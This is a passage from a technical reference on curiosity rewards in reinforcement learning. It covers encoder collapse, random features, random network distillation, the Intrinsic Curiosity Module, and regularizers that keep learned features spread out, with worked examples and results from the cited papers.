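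Min and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because the evaluations differ in size. Most of the models ran for 50 episodes with one random seed, while one healthy model had a later evaluation with five seeds. A success rate from 50 episodes has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so chance in the evaluation episodes probably does not explain drops of 26 to 90 points, although a second training run might give different figures. The system is a planner with no curiosity reward, but a curious agent rewarded with this prediction error would have lost more than 99.99% of its reward. Task success is also an unreliable sign of collapse, since one collapsed model still succeeded 48% of the time.

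*SADL* (2026) tracked one model's decline as it trained on four control tasks with a regularizer in place. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, the effective rank fell from 13.74 to 6.64 and control success from 55.67% to 24.75%. The average cosine between the features of different observations rose from 0.910 to 0.997, so they pointed in almost the same direction. This was a single run, and the declines in rank and success could share a cause. But in all 13 runs with a severely low rank, the problem was already visible in the image encoder, and the forward model was never the first part to fail, which supports monitoring the encoder's output directly.

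*R2R2* (2026) tracked effective rank while training a simulated humanoid to run, with 20 network updates per environment step, and found that the rank fell progressively in its baseline agent. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent playing a version of Pong with sparse rewards. No points were scored during the agent's early random play, and its features collapsed. After several million frames, the features' rank rose sharply, and the agent solved the game soon afterwards.

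A modest decline in rank is less informative. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimated the rank from 5,000 stored observations at a time and found that it fell in most Atari games after the first 10 million frames. A slow fall is therefore a reason to run the probe but not yet to stop training.

### When the encoder is not to blame

A curious agent can also run out of reward because it has learned everything it can reach. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. using curiosity alone and then moved it to Level 3. It covered an average distance of 319 there with no further training, but only 98 after 1.5 million more iterations of curiosity training on that level. Pathak and colleagues attribute the drop to a "curiosity blockade", a point too hard for the agent to get past. In their account, the agent had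 already learned to predict everything before that point, so its reward was almost zero, and updates based on so little reward slowly degraded the policy. On Level 2, the same procedure raised the distance from 32 to 466, so further training was not harmful in itself.

This explanation comes from the agent's behavior, not from measurements of its features. If it is right, the standard deviations, effective rank and probe accuracy should all have stayed healthy, and the normalized loss and reference loss should both have been low. Frames from beyond the blockade would provide a further test, since a healthy encoder and forward model should produce large errors on them, while a thoroughly collapsed pair would produce almost none. The remedy also differs from the one for collapse, because the agent needs a way past the obstacle, which a new encoder wouldn't provide.

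A forward model that learns too fast is harder to tell apart from collapse. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in GLANCE, a method for agents built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text. Before each action, the agent describes in words what it expects to see next. A small network called the projector converts the model's internal state at the end of that description into a prediction of the next image's features. The target comes from a moving-average copy of the image encoder. GLANCE rescales the prediction and the target to length one, then adds their squared distance, multiplied by 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the task, to the task reward. The same distance is the training loss for the projector and the image encoder, while the language model stays frozen.

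The language model already contains so much information that the projector quickly learns an easy mapping to the targets, before the image encoder has time to adapt. The reward then vanishes early, which Li and colleagues call "curiosity drain". To counter this, they monitor how much the loss changes from one step to the next. When the change stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, they reset the projector to random weights and keep the image encoder. The loss jumps and familiar situations become rewarding again. In their plots, the success rate rises after each jump. Without the resets, agents on a box-pushing puzzle and a navigation task started well but did worse later in training.

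If the image encoder had collapsed, the loss would also be flat and would trigger the same reset. The loss would then jump, because a random projector's output won't match even a constant target, but it should fall again very quickly, since the projector has only one vector to learn. A jump after a reset therefore doesn't prove that the encoder is healthy. Measuring the spread of the target features just before the reset would distinguish a healthy encoder from a collapsed one, and it requires only one pass of the saved images through the encoder.

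## Freezing the encoder: pixels and random features

The simplest way to prevent collapse is to never train the encoder. All the ways described so far that an encoder can become constant require training φ. If φ stays fixed, the forward loss on a saved set of transitions can fall only because the forward model improves, as with the reference loss above.

The drawback of a frozen encoder is that it can't learn which parts of an observation matter. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues judge features for curiosity by three criteria: they should be compact, so that the forward model has few numbers to predict; sufficient, meaning they contain everything important; and stable, meaning the same observation always gets the same features. Raw pixels are sufficient and stable but not compact. The features from a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) with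 frozen random weights are stable, but whether they are compact and sufficient depends on the network and the environment.

### Raw pixels

With φ(x) = x, the forward model has to predict every pixel. Burda and colleagues shrink each game screen to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels and stack the last four screens, so each observation contains 28,224 numbers. Their random encoder reduces these to 512.

Squared distance counts every pixel equally, so the reward depends mostly on whatever changes many pixels by large amounts. In Burda and colleagues' comparison of feature types, the agents that predicted pixels did poorly in every environment, perhaps because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Predicting raw observations makes more sense when they are already short lists of meaningful numbers, such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

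### Why random features keep information

An untrained network can still produce useful features, because random weighted sums of many numbers tend to preserve distances. Suppose the pixels of two frames differ by the vector d, and each of k features is a weighted sum of the pixels, with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance 1/k. In each feature, the two frames then differ by a random amount with mean zero and variance ‖d‖²/k. The squares of these k differences add up to ‖d‖² on average, which is the squared distance between the original frames. A single feature could be far off, but the errors average out, and the relative standard deviation of the sum is √(2/k), or about 6% for 512 features.

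The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this from one pair of frames to all pairs at once. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) quotes a version by Dasgupta and Gupta with explicit constants. Take any n points and an error ε between 0 and 1. If

k ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³)

then some linear map to k dimensions keeps the squared distance between every two points within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Drawing Gaussian weights repeatedly will eventually produce such a map. For one draw to succeed with high probability, k has to be somewhat larger.

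With k = 512, the formula gives an ε of about 0.38 for 1,000 frames, so every squared distance stays between 62% and 138% of its original value. For 10,000 frames ε is about 0.45, and for a million it is about 0.60. This is a loose guarantee for an agent that sees millions of frames, but it bounds the error for the worst pair of frames, and a typical pair's squared distance is off by only about 6%. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for 28,224 inputs as for 7,056.

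### What changes in a nonlinear network

The lemma applies to linear maps, while a real encoder has several layers with a nonlinear function between them. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, give the known formula for a wide, fully connected random layer with ReLU. If two inputs have cosine similarity ρ, their outputs have a similarity of about

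ρ′ = ( √(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ ) / π

Two inputs at right angles start with a similarity of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The similarity keeps rising towards 1 with more layers, so even before training, a deep network of this kind maps all inputs of the same length to nearly the same point. Freezing the network would preserve this collapse.

Convolutional networks better preserve the similarity between images. Nachum and colleagues passed random pairs of images from three standard datasets through a single random convolutional layer with ReLU, and the similarity within each pair hardly changed. They attribute this to natural images containing large patches of nearly uniform color, much larger than the filters. Game screens with flat backgrounds should behave similarly, although the result covers only one layer.

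The scale of the input matters too, because a frozen network can't adjust to it. Burda and colleagues run a random agent for 10,000 steps, then use the mean and standard deviation of its observations to normalize all later observations. This keeps the features from starting out with very small variance. A designer should still check the features' standard deviations and effective rank before training, and draw new weights or change the architecture if either measure is poor.

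In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues measured how much information a frozen random convolutional network retains. They trained linear probes on its 256 features to predict facts such as the player's position in 22 Atari games. The average F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.44, compared with 0.14 for always guessing the most common value and 0.82 for a network trained on the correct answers. Random features therefore keep a good deal of the information in a form that a linear probe can read, but far from all of it.

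### A key of nine pixels

Preserving distances is also the main weakness of random features, because the distance between two frames depends on how many pixels differ and by how much, whether or not the difference matters. For example, a key measuring 3 by 3 pixels on an 84 by 84 screen covers 9 of 7,056 pixels, or about 0.13%. If each of its pixels differs from the background by 1 unit, the squared distance between the frames with and without the key is 9, and linear random features approximately preserve this. If the forward model predicts everything except the key, the agent therefore receives a reward of about 9.

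The key may open the only door out of the room, but an unpredicted new room that changes half the pixels by 1 unit gives a reward of about 3,528, which is 392 times as much as the key gives. A 30 by 30 patch of flickering leaves, with a variance of 1 in each pixel, gives about 900 at every step for as long as the agent watches. The forward model's ordinary errors can also outweigh the key's reward. If the model misses every pixel by 0.1, the squared errors add up to about 71, and the key raises the reward only to about 80. Reward normalization doesn't help, since it divides all these rewards by the same number.

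The probes showed the same weakness. Anand and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.19 with random features for the positions of small objects, such as the ball in Pong, compared with 0.14 for guessing and 0.66 for the trained network. Random features did much better on the score, lives and other display items, at 0.58. A linear probe may miss information that a nonlinear forward model could use, but that information wouldn't increase the reward for the key.

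Raw pixels have the same problem. Anand and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict or reconstruct images often miss small objects because getting a few pixels wrong adds so little to the loss.

### A target that never moves

Apart from preventing collapse, the main benefit of freezing the encoder is a more stable reward. Burda and colleagues explain that a curiosity reward changes during training because the forward model learns and because the features may change. The method depends on the forward model learning, but changes in the features only make the reward harder for the policy to learn from.

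In the earlier doorway example, the forward model eventually predicted (0.9, 1.3) for a room with features (1.0, 1.3), and the reward fell to 0.01. If the encoder were still training and moved the room's features to (1.2, 1.3), the reward would rise ninefold to 0.09, even though the doorway was already familiar. With a frozen encoder, the same observation always gives the forward model the same target. Burda and colleagues offer this as one reason random features did surprisingly well in their comparison.

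Training an encoder first and then freezing it would give the same stability. But the training would need frames from the whole environment, which the agent hasn't explored yet. Random actions mostly produce frames from near the starting point, so features trained on them may not suit rooms the agent reaches later.

A frozen target can't improve during training. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor et al., 2022) found that fixed random targets did much worse than slowly updated ones on hard Atari games.

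Freezing the encoder also keeps the environment's randomness in the reward. A frozen encoder can't learn to drop noisy features as a trained one can, so the agent keeps earning a reward for watching unpredictable motion, such as moving leaves.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation also uses a frozen random network, but its reward doesn't depend on predicting what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it with the reward

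rₜ = ‖ ĝ(xₜ₊₁) − g(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here g is a network frozen at its random initial weights, and ĝ is a second network, the predictor, that learns to reproduce g's output. Both receive the same observation, and neither receives the action or the previous observation. There is no forward model. The method is easy to confuse with a forward model on random features. A table in the survey by Xie and colleagues gives the forward-model formula for it, although the survey's text correctly describes it as a method that doesn't model dynamics.

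The reward measures how unfamiliar an observation is. The predictor trains on frames the agent has visited, and its errors are usually larger on frames unlike those. To illustrate this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when the training set contained more examples of that digit.

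Collapse can't happen here, because training never changes g. A predictor could in principle learn to copy g on every possible input, which would also remove the reward everywhere, but in the digit experiment gradient descent didn't generalize that far.

The full procedure starts with random actions, which provide initial estimates of each pixel's mean and standard deviation. Then 128 copies of the game run for 128 steps each. The agent computes the novelty reward for every new observation, normalizes it, and combines it with the game's reward to update the policy. The predictor trains on a random quarter of the new frames, and the cycle repeats. The agent estimates future novelty rewards and future game rewards separately, so that novelty rewards can continue past "game over" while game rewards stop there. If novelty rewards stopped there too, the agent might avoid a risky move that could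 lead to a new room.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games with sparse rewards. They also built a version that differed only in predicting the random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The table gives the average final game scores.

| Game | Random network distillation | Forward model on random features | Game reward only | Average human |
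|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The main result is the score on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must collect keys and cross many rooms before it earns much reward. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But scores on this game vary widely between runs, and Burda and colleagues' results differed greatly when they repeated their best setting with ten random seeds instead of five. On three of the six games, adding the method to the game reward made little difference.

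The forward-model agent failed on Montezuma's Revenge because of noise. The games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where the prediction error never went away. Random network distillation doesn't reward this for long, because both rooms soon become familiar. It may still reward a source of endlessly new images, since each one could be unfamiliar to the predictor.

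The method's normalization may also help with small objects. It divides each pixel by its standard deviation and limits the result to between −5 and 5. A pixel that is almost always black has a small standard deviation, so a key appearing there could count as 5 units per pixel instead of 1. This would raise the squared distance from 9 to 225, and the new room in the earlier example would be worth about 16 times as much as the key instead of 392 times. In one episode that Burda and colleagues plotted, the reward spiked when the agent picked up objects.

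But novelty alone doesn't lead to long-term planning. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them straight away on easier doors. The agent rarely did this, because the reward for saving the keys was too small.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the prediction error with the disagreement within a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The paper proves that half the average squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 such networks. This supports using the error as a measure of what the agent hasn't learned. However, the proof assumes infinitely wide networks with matching architectures and a fully trained predictor, and none of these assumptions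 holds exactly in a running agent.

The result also shows how much the reward varies across random draws of the weights. In the infinite-width setting, its relative standard deviation is √(2/K), again about 6% for 512 outputs. Real networks may be less consistent. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistent rewards by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution, but its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random target with a distribution of targets and adds regularization so that the networks can keep learning as the reward changes. In its experiments, both changes mattered for reliable exploration.

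## Training the encoder on a second objective

Freezing the encoder prevents collapse but also stops it from learning that a key matters more than a patch of leaves. A trained encoder can learn this without collapsing if it has a second task that it would fail by producing the same features for every observation. Designers have used two such tasks: inferring the agent's last action and reconstructing the observation. They can also add a direct penalty for features that vary too little.

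### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, designed by Pathak and colleagues, has an inverse model as well as an encoder and a forward model. The inverse model takes the features of two consecutive observations and infers which action the agent took between them.

The encoder has four convolutional layers with 32 filters each and outputs 288 features. The inverse model joins the features of both observations, passes these 576 numbers through a layer of 256 units, and outputs one probability for each of the four VizDoom actions. The forward model takes the 288 current features and the action, and predicts the next 288 features through a layer of the same size. The two losses are

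L_inverse = −log p(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊₁))

L_forward = ½ ‖ f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

where p is the probability that the inverse model gave to the true action. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two, alongside the policy's own objective:

(1 − b) L_inverse + b L_forward, with b = 0.2

Only the forward loss goes into the curiosity reward.

A constant encoder gives the inverse model the same input on every transition, so the inverse model always outputs the same four probabilities. Its average loss is lowest when those probabilities match how often the agent takes each action, and that loss equals the entropy of the actions. If the agent takes all four actions equally often, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, and the combined loss of a collapsed encoder is 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11. An encoder whose features always reveal the action has an inverse loss of zero, so its combined loss is lower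 than the collapsed encoder's whenever its forward loss is below about 5.5.

This protection depends on the policy. If the agent moves forward 97% of the time and takes each other action 1% of the time, the entropy is only 0.17, so the inverse model's loss can be low even with a constant encoder. The inverse model can also predict actions without learning what they do. If the policy always turns left at junctions, features that only distinguish junctions from corridors are enough to predict the turn. Including some random actions in the training data reduces both problems, because the current observation doesn't help predict a random action.

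### Does the forward loss also train the encoder?

This way of protecting the features predates its use for curiosity. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a Baxter robot poke objects on a table more than 100,000 times, over 400 hours. They noted that training features on prediction loss alone can shrink them all to zero, and that requiring the action to be inferable from the features avoids this. Their inverse model inferred the location, angle and length of each poke. They trained with the inverse loss plus 0.1 times the forward loss. The robot then used the resulting model to push objects to goal positions.

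In that system, the forward loss clearly trained the encoder, because Agrawal and colleagues wanted it to regularize the features, which it can do only if its gradient reaches them. In a simulated version of the task, the combined loss beat the inverse loss alone with 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, and the two performed similarly with 100,000.

The 2017 paper on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module is ambiguous about whether the forward loss trains the encoder. Its definition of that loss mentions only the forward model's weights, and Pathak and colleagues describe the inverse model as learning the feature space in which the forward model then predicts. But the overall objective, read literally, trains the encoder on both losses, because it minimizes them over the weights of all the networks with no stop-gradient. They also describe their approach as jointly training the two models to learn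 a feature space.

The choice of optimizer also makes it likely, though not certain, that both losses trained the encoder. The experiments used Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Multiplying a loss by 0.2 therefore hardly changes the updates to weights that receive gradients from that loss alone. If the encoder learned only from the inverse loss, b would have almost no effect. Checking the gradients in the original code would settle the question.

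In the code for Burda and colleagues' large-scale study, the encoder that defines the reward is trained only on its separate task, not by the forward loss. The file *dynamics.py* applies a stop-gradient to both the features that enter the forward model and the target. With one setting, the forward model instead reads the frames through its own convolutional network, which the forward loss does train, but the stop-gradient on the target remains. Two systems that both use "inverse-dynamics features" can therefore differ in whether the forward loss pushes their features to shrink.

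### Shrinking features under the combined loss

If the forward loss does train the encoder, the inverse loss discourages collapse but not scale shrinkage. The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose the encoder halves all its features and the inverse model doubles the weights with which its first layer reads them. The inverse model then outputs the same probabilities as before, so its loss doesn't change. By the scaling rule, the attainable forward loss falls to a quarter. For any factor k, the combined loss becomes

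(1 − b) L_inverse + b k² L_forward

Unless the forward model predicts perfectly, a smaller k always gives a lower loss, so the reward can fall towards zero while the features keep all the information about the action. The encoder in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module can't rescale its output exactly, because its last layer applies ELU, a nonlinear function. But ELU is nearly linear around zero, so rescaling becomes easier as the features get smaller.

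The speed of the shrinkage depends on how fast the inverse model adapts. The earlier one-dimensional example, x′ = x + a + e with φ(x) = w x, illustrates this. The action a and the noise e each have variance 1. The inverse model estimates the action as v (w x′ − w x), where v is trainable. The combined loss is 0.8 times the squared error of this estimate plus 0.2 times the forward loss, and the step size is 0.05. Training starts at w = 1 and v = 0.5, the best v for that w.

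| Gradient steps | Reward if v is always optimal | Reward if v learns at the same rate as w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.13 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | about 0.06 |
| 4,000 | practically 0 | about 0.03 |

When v learns by ordinary gradient steps, it lags behind the value that a smaller w requires, and the resulting error in the action estimate pushes w back up. The reward still falls, but each halving takes about three times as many steps as training has already run. In a real agent, this could look like a curiosity reward that fades gradually as the forward model learns. If the agent adds this reward to one from the environment, curiosity's share of the total also shrinks.

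Normalizing the features before they enter the forward loss prevents the shrinkage. If the network divides each feature by its standard deviation over the batch, multiplying the feature by k also multiplies the standard deviation by k, and the two cancel. Rescaling the whole feature vector to length one is not enough, for the same reason a cosine loss isn't. Stop-gradients on both encoder outputs also remove the pressure to shrink, but they don't hold the scale constant. The inverse loss could then make the features grow, since larger features can help the inverse model give the right action a probability closer to 1.

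Experiments with planners suggest that the inverse loss sometimes fails to prevent even full collapse. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) trained an encoder on the forward loss plus the squared error of an inverse model that predicted continuous actions. On Reacher, where the agent moves a two-joint arm into a target position, one of three training runs reached a success rate of 68%. The other two collapsed, with success rates of 11.5% and 13.5%. Boylan and Hokamp argue that these runs collapsed because many different sequences of arm movements end in similar positions, so even good features improve the action estimate only a little, while shrinking the features keeps lowering the forward loss.

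In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) used the same kind of inverse loss as their only protection against collapse, and their planners were competitive with those trained under a constraint on feature spread. They adjusted the weight of the loss for each environment, whereas Boylan and Hokamp used one weight for all tasks. An inverse loss can be enough to prevent collapse, but a weight that works in one environment may not work in another.

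### The VizDoom tests

Pathak and colleagues tested the module on the nine-room VizDoom map at three levels of difficulty. In the "dense" setting, each episode starts at one of 17 places chosen at random, some of them close to the vest. In the "sparse" setting, each episode starts in a room 270 steps from the vest under an optimal policy, and in the "very sparse" setting, in a room 350 steps away. They compared the module with an agent that had no curiosity reward and with a pixel version, in which they removed the inverse model and had the forward model predict the next image.

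| Setting | No curiosity reward | Pixel prediction | Intrinsic Curiosity Module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Learned more slowly | Did worse than the module | Learned fastest |
| Sparse | Failed | Learned about as fast as the module | Succeeded |
| Very sparse | Never reached the vest | Never reached the vest | Perfect score in 66% of runs |

The plots show three runs per method, so 66% probably means two runs out of three, which is weak evidence that the module works better than pixel prediction. If the two methods were equally good and two of their six runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-five chance that both successes came from the module. The "sparse" setting doesn't show a clear difference between them either. Pathak and colleagues suggest that pixel prediction is easier there because every episode starts among the same wall textures.

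A different test gives stronger support for the features. Pathak and colleagues replaced a fixed region covering 40% of the image with white noise and reran the "sparse" task. The pixel version, which had solved the task without noise, now struggled, while the module still reached a perfect score. The inverse loss should have this effect, since random pixels contain no information about the agent's action.

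However, the noise was on the screen wherever the agent went. It could drown out the useful part of a pixel reward, but it couldn't attract the agent to a particular place, as leaves or a flickering television could. The agent also couldn't trigger the noise. If it could, the noise would help identify the agent's action, and training would tend to make the encoder represent the noise.

In another test, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in one map, then moved it to the "very sparse" task in a map with a different layout and textures. The agent learned faster and earned more reward than one that started from scratch with both the curiosity and task rewards. The pixel version failed completely. The agent trained on curiosity had therefore learned something about moving through rooms in general.

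Pathak and colleagues also claim that the module "does not learn degenerate solutions". Their evidence is the test described earlier, in which agents rewarded with random noise never reached the vest. This shows that random rewards aren't enough to solve the task, so the module's reward must have contained useful information in the runs that succeeded. But an encoder whose features have shrunk or lost some directions of variation can still produce a reward good enough for this map, so the test doesn't show that the features were healthy. The claim also doesn't explain why a third of the "very sparse" runs failed.

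A more direct test would train the same encoder with b = 1, so that only the forward loss shapes it, and with b = 0, so that only the inverse loss does. Comparing the feature spread in those runs with that in the standard run would show whether the forward loss causes collapse in this agent and how much the inverse loss prevents it. The paper reports neither comparison.

### What action prediction leaves out

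Training an encoder to reveal actions provides no direct signal to represent anything that doesn't help identify the last action. This leaves out things that affect the agent but that it can't control, which Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover. An approaching car, for example, looks the same whether the agent has just stepped left or right.

Ivashkov and colleagues show this filtering in a simple environment. Each observation is a white image with colored dots, and the agent's actions move some of them. The encoder has 64 features, but when the agent controls one dot, almost all the variation lies in two directions, which correspond to the dot's coordinates. Adding a dot that moved at random didn't increase the number of important directions. In every version they tried, that number matched the number of coordinates the agent controlled. Dropping the random dot is useful if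 it represents something irrelevant to the agent, such as a leaf, but the encoder would have the same reason to drop it if it represented an enemy.

Inverse-dynamics training can also leave the encoder with a poor representation of objects that the agent controls only occasionally. Boylan and Hokamp used linear probes to examine an encoder's features on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. With inverse-dynamics training, the probe for the block's orientation had an R² of about 0.51, compared with 0.79 for an encoder trained with a constraint on feature spread. The planner's success rate was also lower, at 85.5% to 86.7% compared with 93.2%. The planner needs the block's orientation to choose where to push, but most actions don't touch the block, so its orientation rarely helps to identify the action.

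The forward loss can recover some of what the inverse loss misses, which is an argument against blocking it. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an encoder trained on the forward loss and on a second task, predicting some quantity from the current observation. They proved that if the environment is deterministic and both losses reach zero, two observations must have different features whenever they differ in that quantity, or whenever taking the same sequence of actions from each would lead to observations that differ in it. In the second case, the features must differ because the forward model has to predict different outcomes from them.

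They tested this with images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the reward to predict is 1 for one particular count and 0 for all others. When trained on the reward alone, the encoder separated the counts only roughly, into three groups. When trained on the forward loss alone, it collapsed. When trained on both, its features formed nine clusters, one for each count, even though the reward has only two values.

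In the earlier key example, the encoder may therefore have to represent whether the agent is holding the key. Stepping towards a locked door moves the agent only if it has the key, so the forward model needs that information to predict the features after the step. But this requirement applies only once the training data includes attempts to open the door, by which time the agent has already found out what the key is for. The theorem also doesn't directly cover inverse models, which infer the action from two observations instead of predicting a quantity from one. It guarantees that features differ but not by how much, so their scale can still shrink.

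Yu and colleagues also tried a second task that did not require them to choose which parts of the image matter. They trained the encoder to predict the outputs of a fixed random linear map of the image. The encoder gave almost all observations distinct features, and a decoder could recover the objects' positions and some of their colors and shapes, but the features no longer grouped images by count. The task prevents collapse, but it brings back the main weakness of random features, which is that they treat all pixels alike.

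### Reconstructing the observation

An autoencoder trains the encoder together with a decoder, D, that has to rebuild the observation from its features. The loss is

L_reconstruction = ‖ D(φ(x)) − x ‖²

With a constant encoder, the decoder can only output one image, and the best choice is the average of all observations. The loss is then the total variance of the pixels, so the encoder can lower it by representing almost anything that varies. Unlike with the inverse loss, this is true whatever actions the policy chooses, as long as the observations differ.

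The disadvantage is that the loss weights a feature by how much it changes the pixels. Suppose the 3 by 3 key is visible in half of all frames and changes each of its pixels by 1 unit. Ignoring it adds 9 × ¼ = 2.25 to the average loss. Ignoring a branch that sways as one piece between two positions and changes 900 pixels by the same amount adds 225. If the encoder has room for only one more feature, representing the branch lowers the loss 100 times as much as representing the key. If the branch moves unpredictably, the agent keeps earning reward for watching it, as with the leaves.

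The reconstruction loss penalizes an autoencoder even less for ignoring rare events. If the key is missing from only 1% of the frames, because the agent has seldom picked it up, ignoring the key adds about 0.09 to the loss. Yet rare events are the ones that curiosity is supposed to lead the agent to.

An autoencoder with few features does filter out some noise. If 900 pixels flicker independently with variance 1, no single feature can describe more than a small part of the pattern, so each one lowers the loss by only about 1. The encoder would represent the key first, because the key changes nine pixels together. It tends to keep large, coordinated changes, such as moving backgrounds, shadows and swaying branches. Ivashkov and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid reconstruction when training models for control.

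A variational autoencoder, or VAE, outputs a Gaussian distribution over features for each observation and adds a penalty:

L_VAE = reconstruction loss + KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for the features z, N(0, I) is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. Encoding more information raises the penalty, so the encoder tends to drop details that do little for the reconstruction, probably including a 9-pixel key.

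The VAE's penalty also discourages scale shrinkage. If the forward loss trains a plain autoencoder, the encoder can halve its features and the decoder can double its weights to compensate, as an inverse model can. A VAE's encoder would also have to shrink the noise in its features to keep the same information, and the penalty rises as the noise gets much smaller than 1. Stop-gradients are a simpler solution, because they keep the forward loss from training either kind of encoder.

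### Constraining the spread of the features

A designer can also forbid constant features directly. The strictest way is whitening, which forces the features to have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with each other:

minimize L_forward subject to E[φ] = 0 and E[φφᵀ] = I

where E is the average over the data and I is the identity matrix. Hlynsson and colleagues build this into the network. A final layer estimates the directions in which the features vary and divides the variation in each direction by its standard deviation. A constant encoder can't meet the constraint, and no feature can shrink.

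But whitening controls only how much the features vary, not what they represent. Suppose an encoder has two features and could use them to represent any two of three quantities. From one step to the next, 1% of the variation in wall color is unpredictable, as is 5% of the variation in the agent's position and 60% of the variation in whether a door is open. Since every feature has variance 1, representing wall color and position gives a forward loss of 0.06, while representing position and the door gives 0.65. The encoder therefore gets a lower forward loss by leaving out the door. If the encoder instead has more features than there are things to represent, whitening amplifies tiny variations until they count as much as the agent's position.

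A contrastive loss pulls some pairs of features together and pushes others apart. Hlynsson and colleagues use

‖ f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖ + max(0, M − ‖ φ(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₙ) ‖)

where xₙ is an observation that the agent can't reach from xₜ in one action. If its features lie closer than the margin M to those of the true next observation, the loss pushes the two apart. A constant encoder pays the full M on every transition. Hlynsson and colleagues warn against using the prediction instead of φ(xₜ₊₁) in the second term, because the loss would then reward the forward model for predicting badly. They also normalize the features to length one, which gives a fixed margin a consistent meaning.

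Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, derive a contrastive loss from a more general goal, which is to predict the next features while keeping the entropy of the features high:

−log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | φ(xₜ), aₜ) − λ H(φ(xₜ₊₁))

H is the entropy and λ is its weight. Entropy is hard to estimate for long feature vectors, so they replace it with a term that makes the forward model assign low probability to the features of other observations in the batch. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the encoder recovers the separate variables that drive the environment. One condition is that different actions change the environment in sufficiently varied ways, so an agent that repeats a few actions may not supply the data the encoder needs.

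Variance and covariance penalties are a softer version of whitening. A common form, known from an image-learning method called VICReg, is

μ Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ) + ν Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j over the batch, Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between features i and j, and μ and ν are weights. The first sum penalizes features with a standard deviation below 1, and the second penalizes features that duplicate each other. A constant encoder with d features pays μ times d.

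Because these are penalties and not hard constraints, training can lower the forward loss at the expense of a higher penalty. Take a single feature w x, where x has variance 1, and set μ = 1. If half of the variance in the next x is unpredictable, the total loss is lowest at w = 1, and the average reward is 0.5. If all of it is unpredictable, the total loss is lowest at w = 0.5, and the average reward is 0.25. The less predictable feature produces half as much reward because the encoder has shrunk it. This calculation is also this reference's own. Shrinking the feature is useful when it represents leaves but harmful when it represents a room that the forward model could still learn.

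Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replace the separate penalties with one term that pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction:

L_forward + λ · (1/M) Σₘ T(Z uₘ), with λ = 0.1 and M = 1,024

Z contains the features of a batch, and each uₘ is a random direction. T is the Epps–Pulley test, which measures how far the features' projections onto that direction are from a Gaussian distribution. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution is Gaussian if its projection onto every direction is Gaussian. Constant features project to a single point in every direction, so they fail every test.

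Gradients from both terms reach the whole system, with no stop-gradient or moving-average target. Maes and colleagues found that the number of directions hardly affected performance, which leaves λ as the only important setting. LeWorldModel's success rate on PushT was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier system, which used seven loss terms. The experiments by Min and colleagues, described earlier, show that the Gaussian term prevents collapse in practice.

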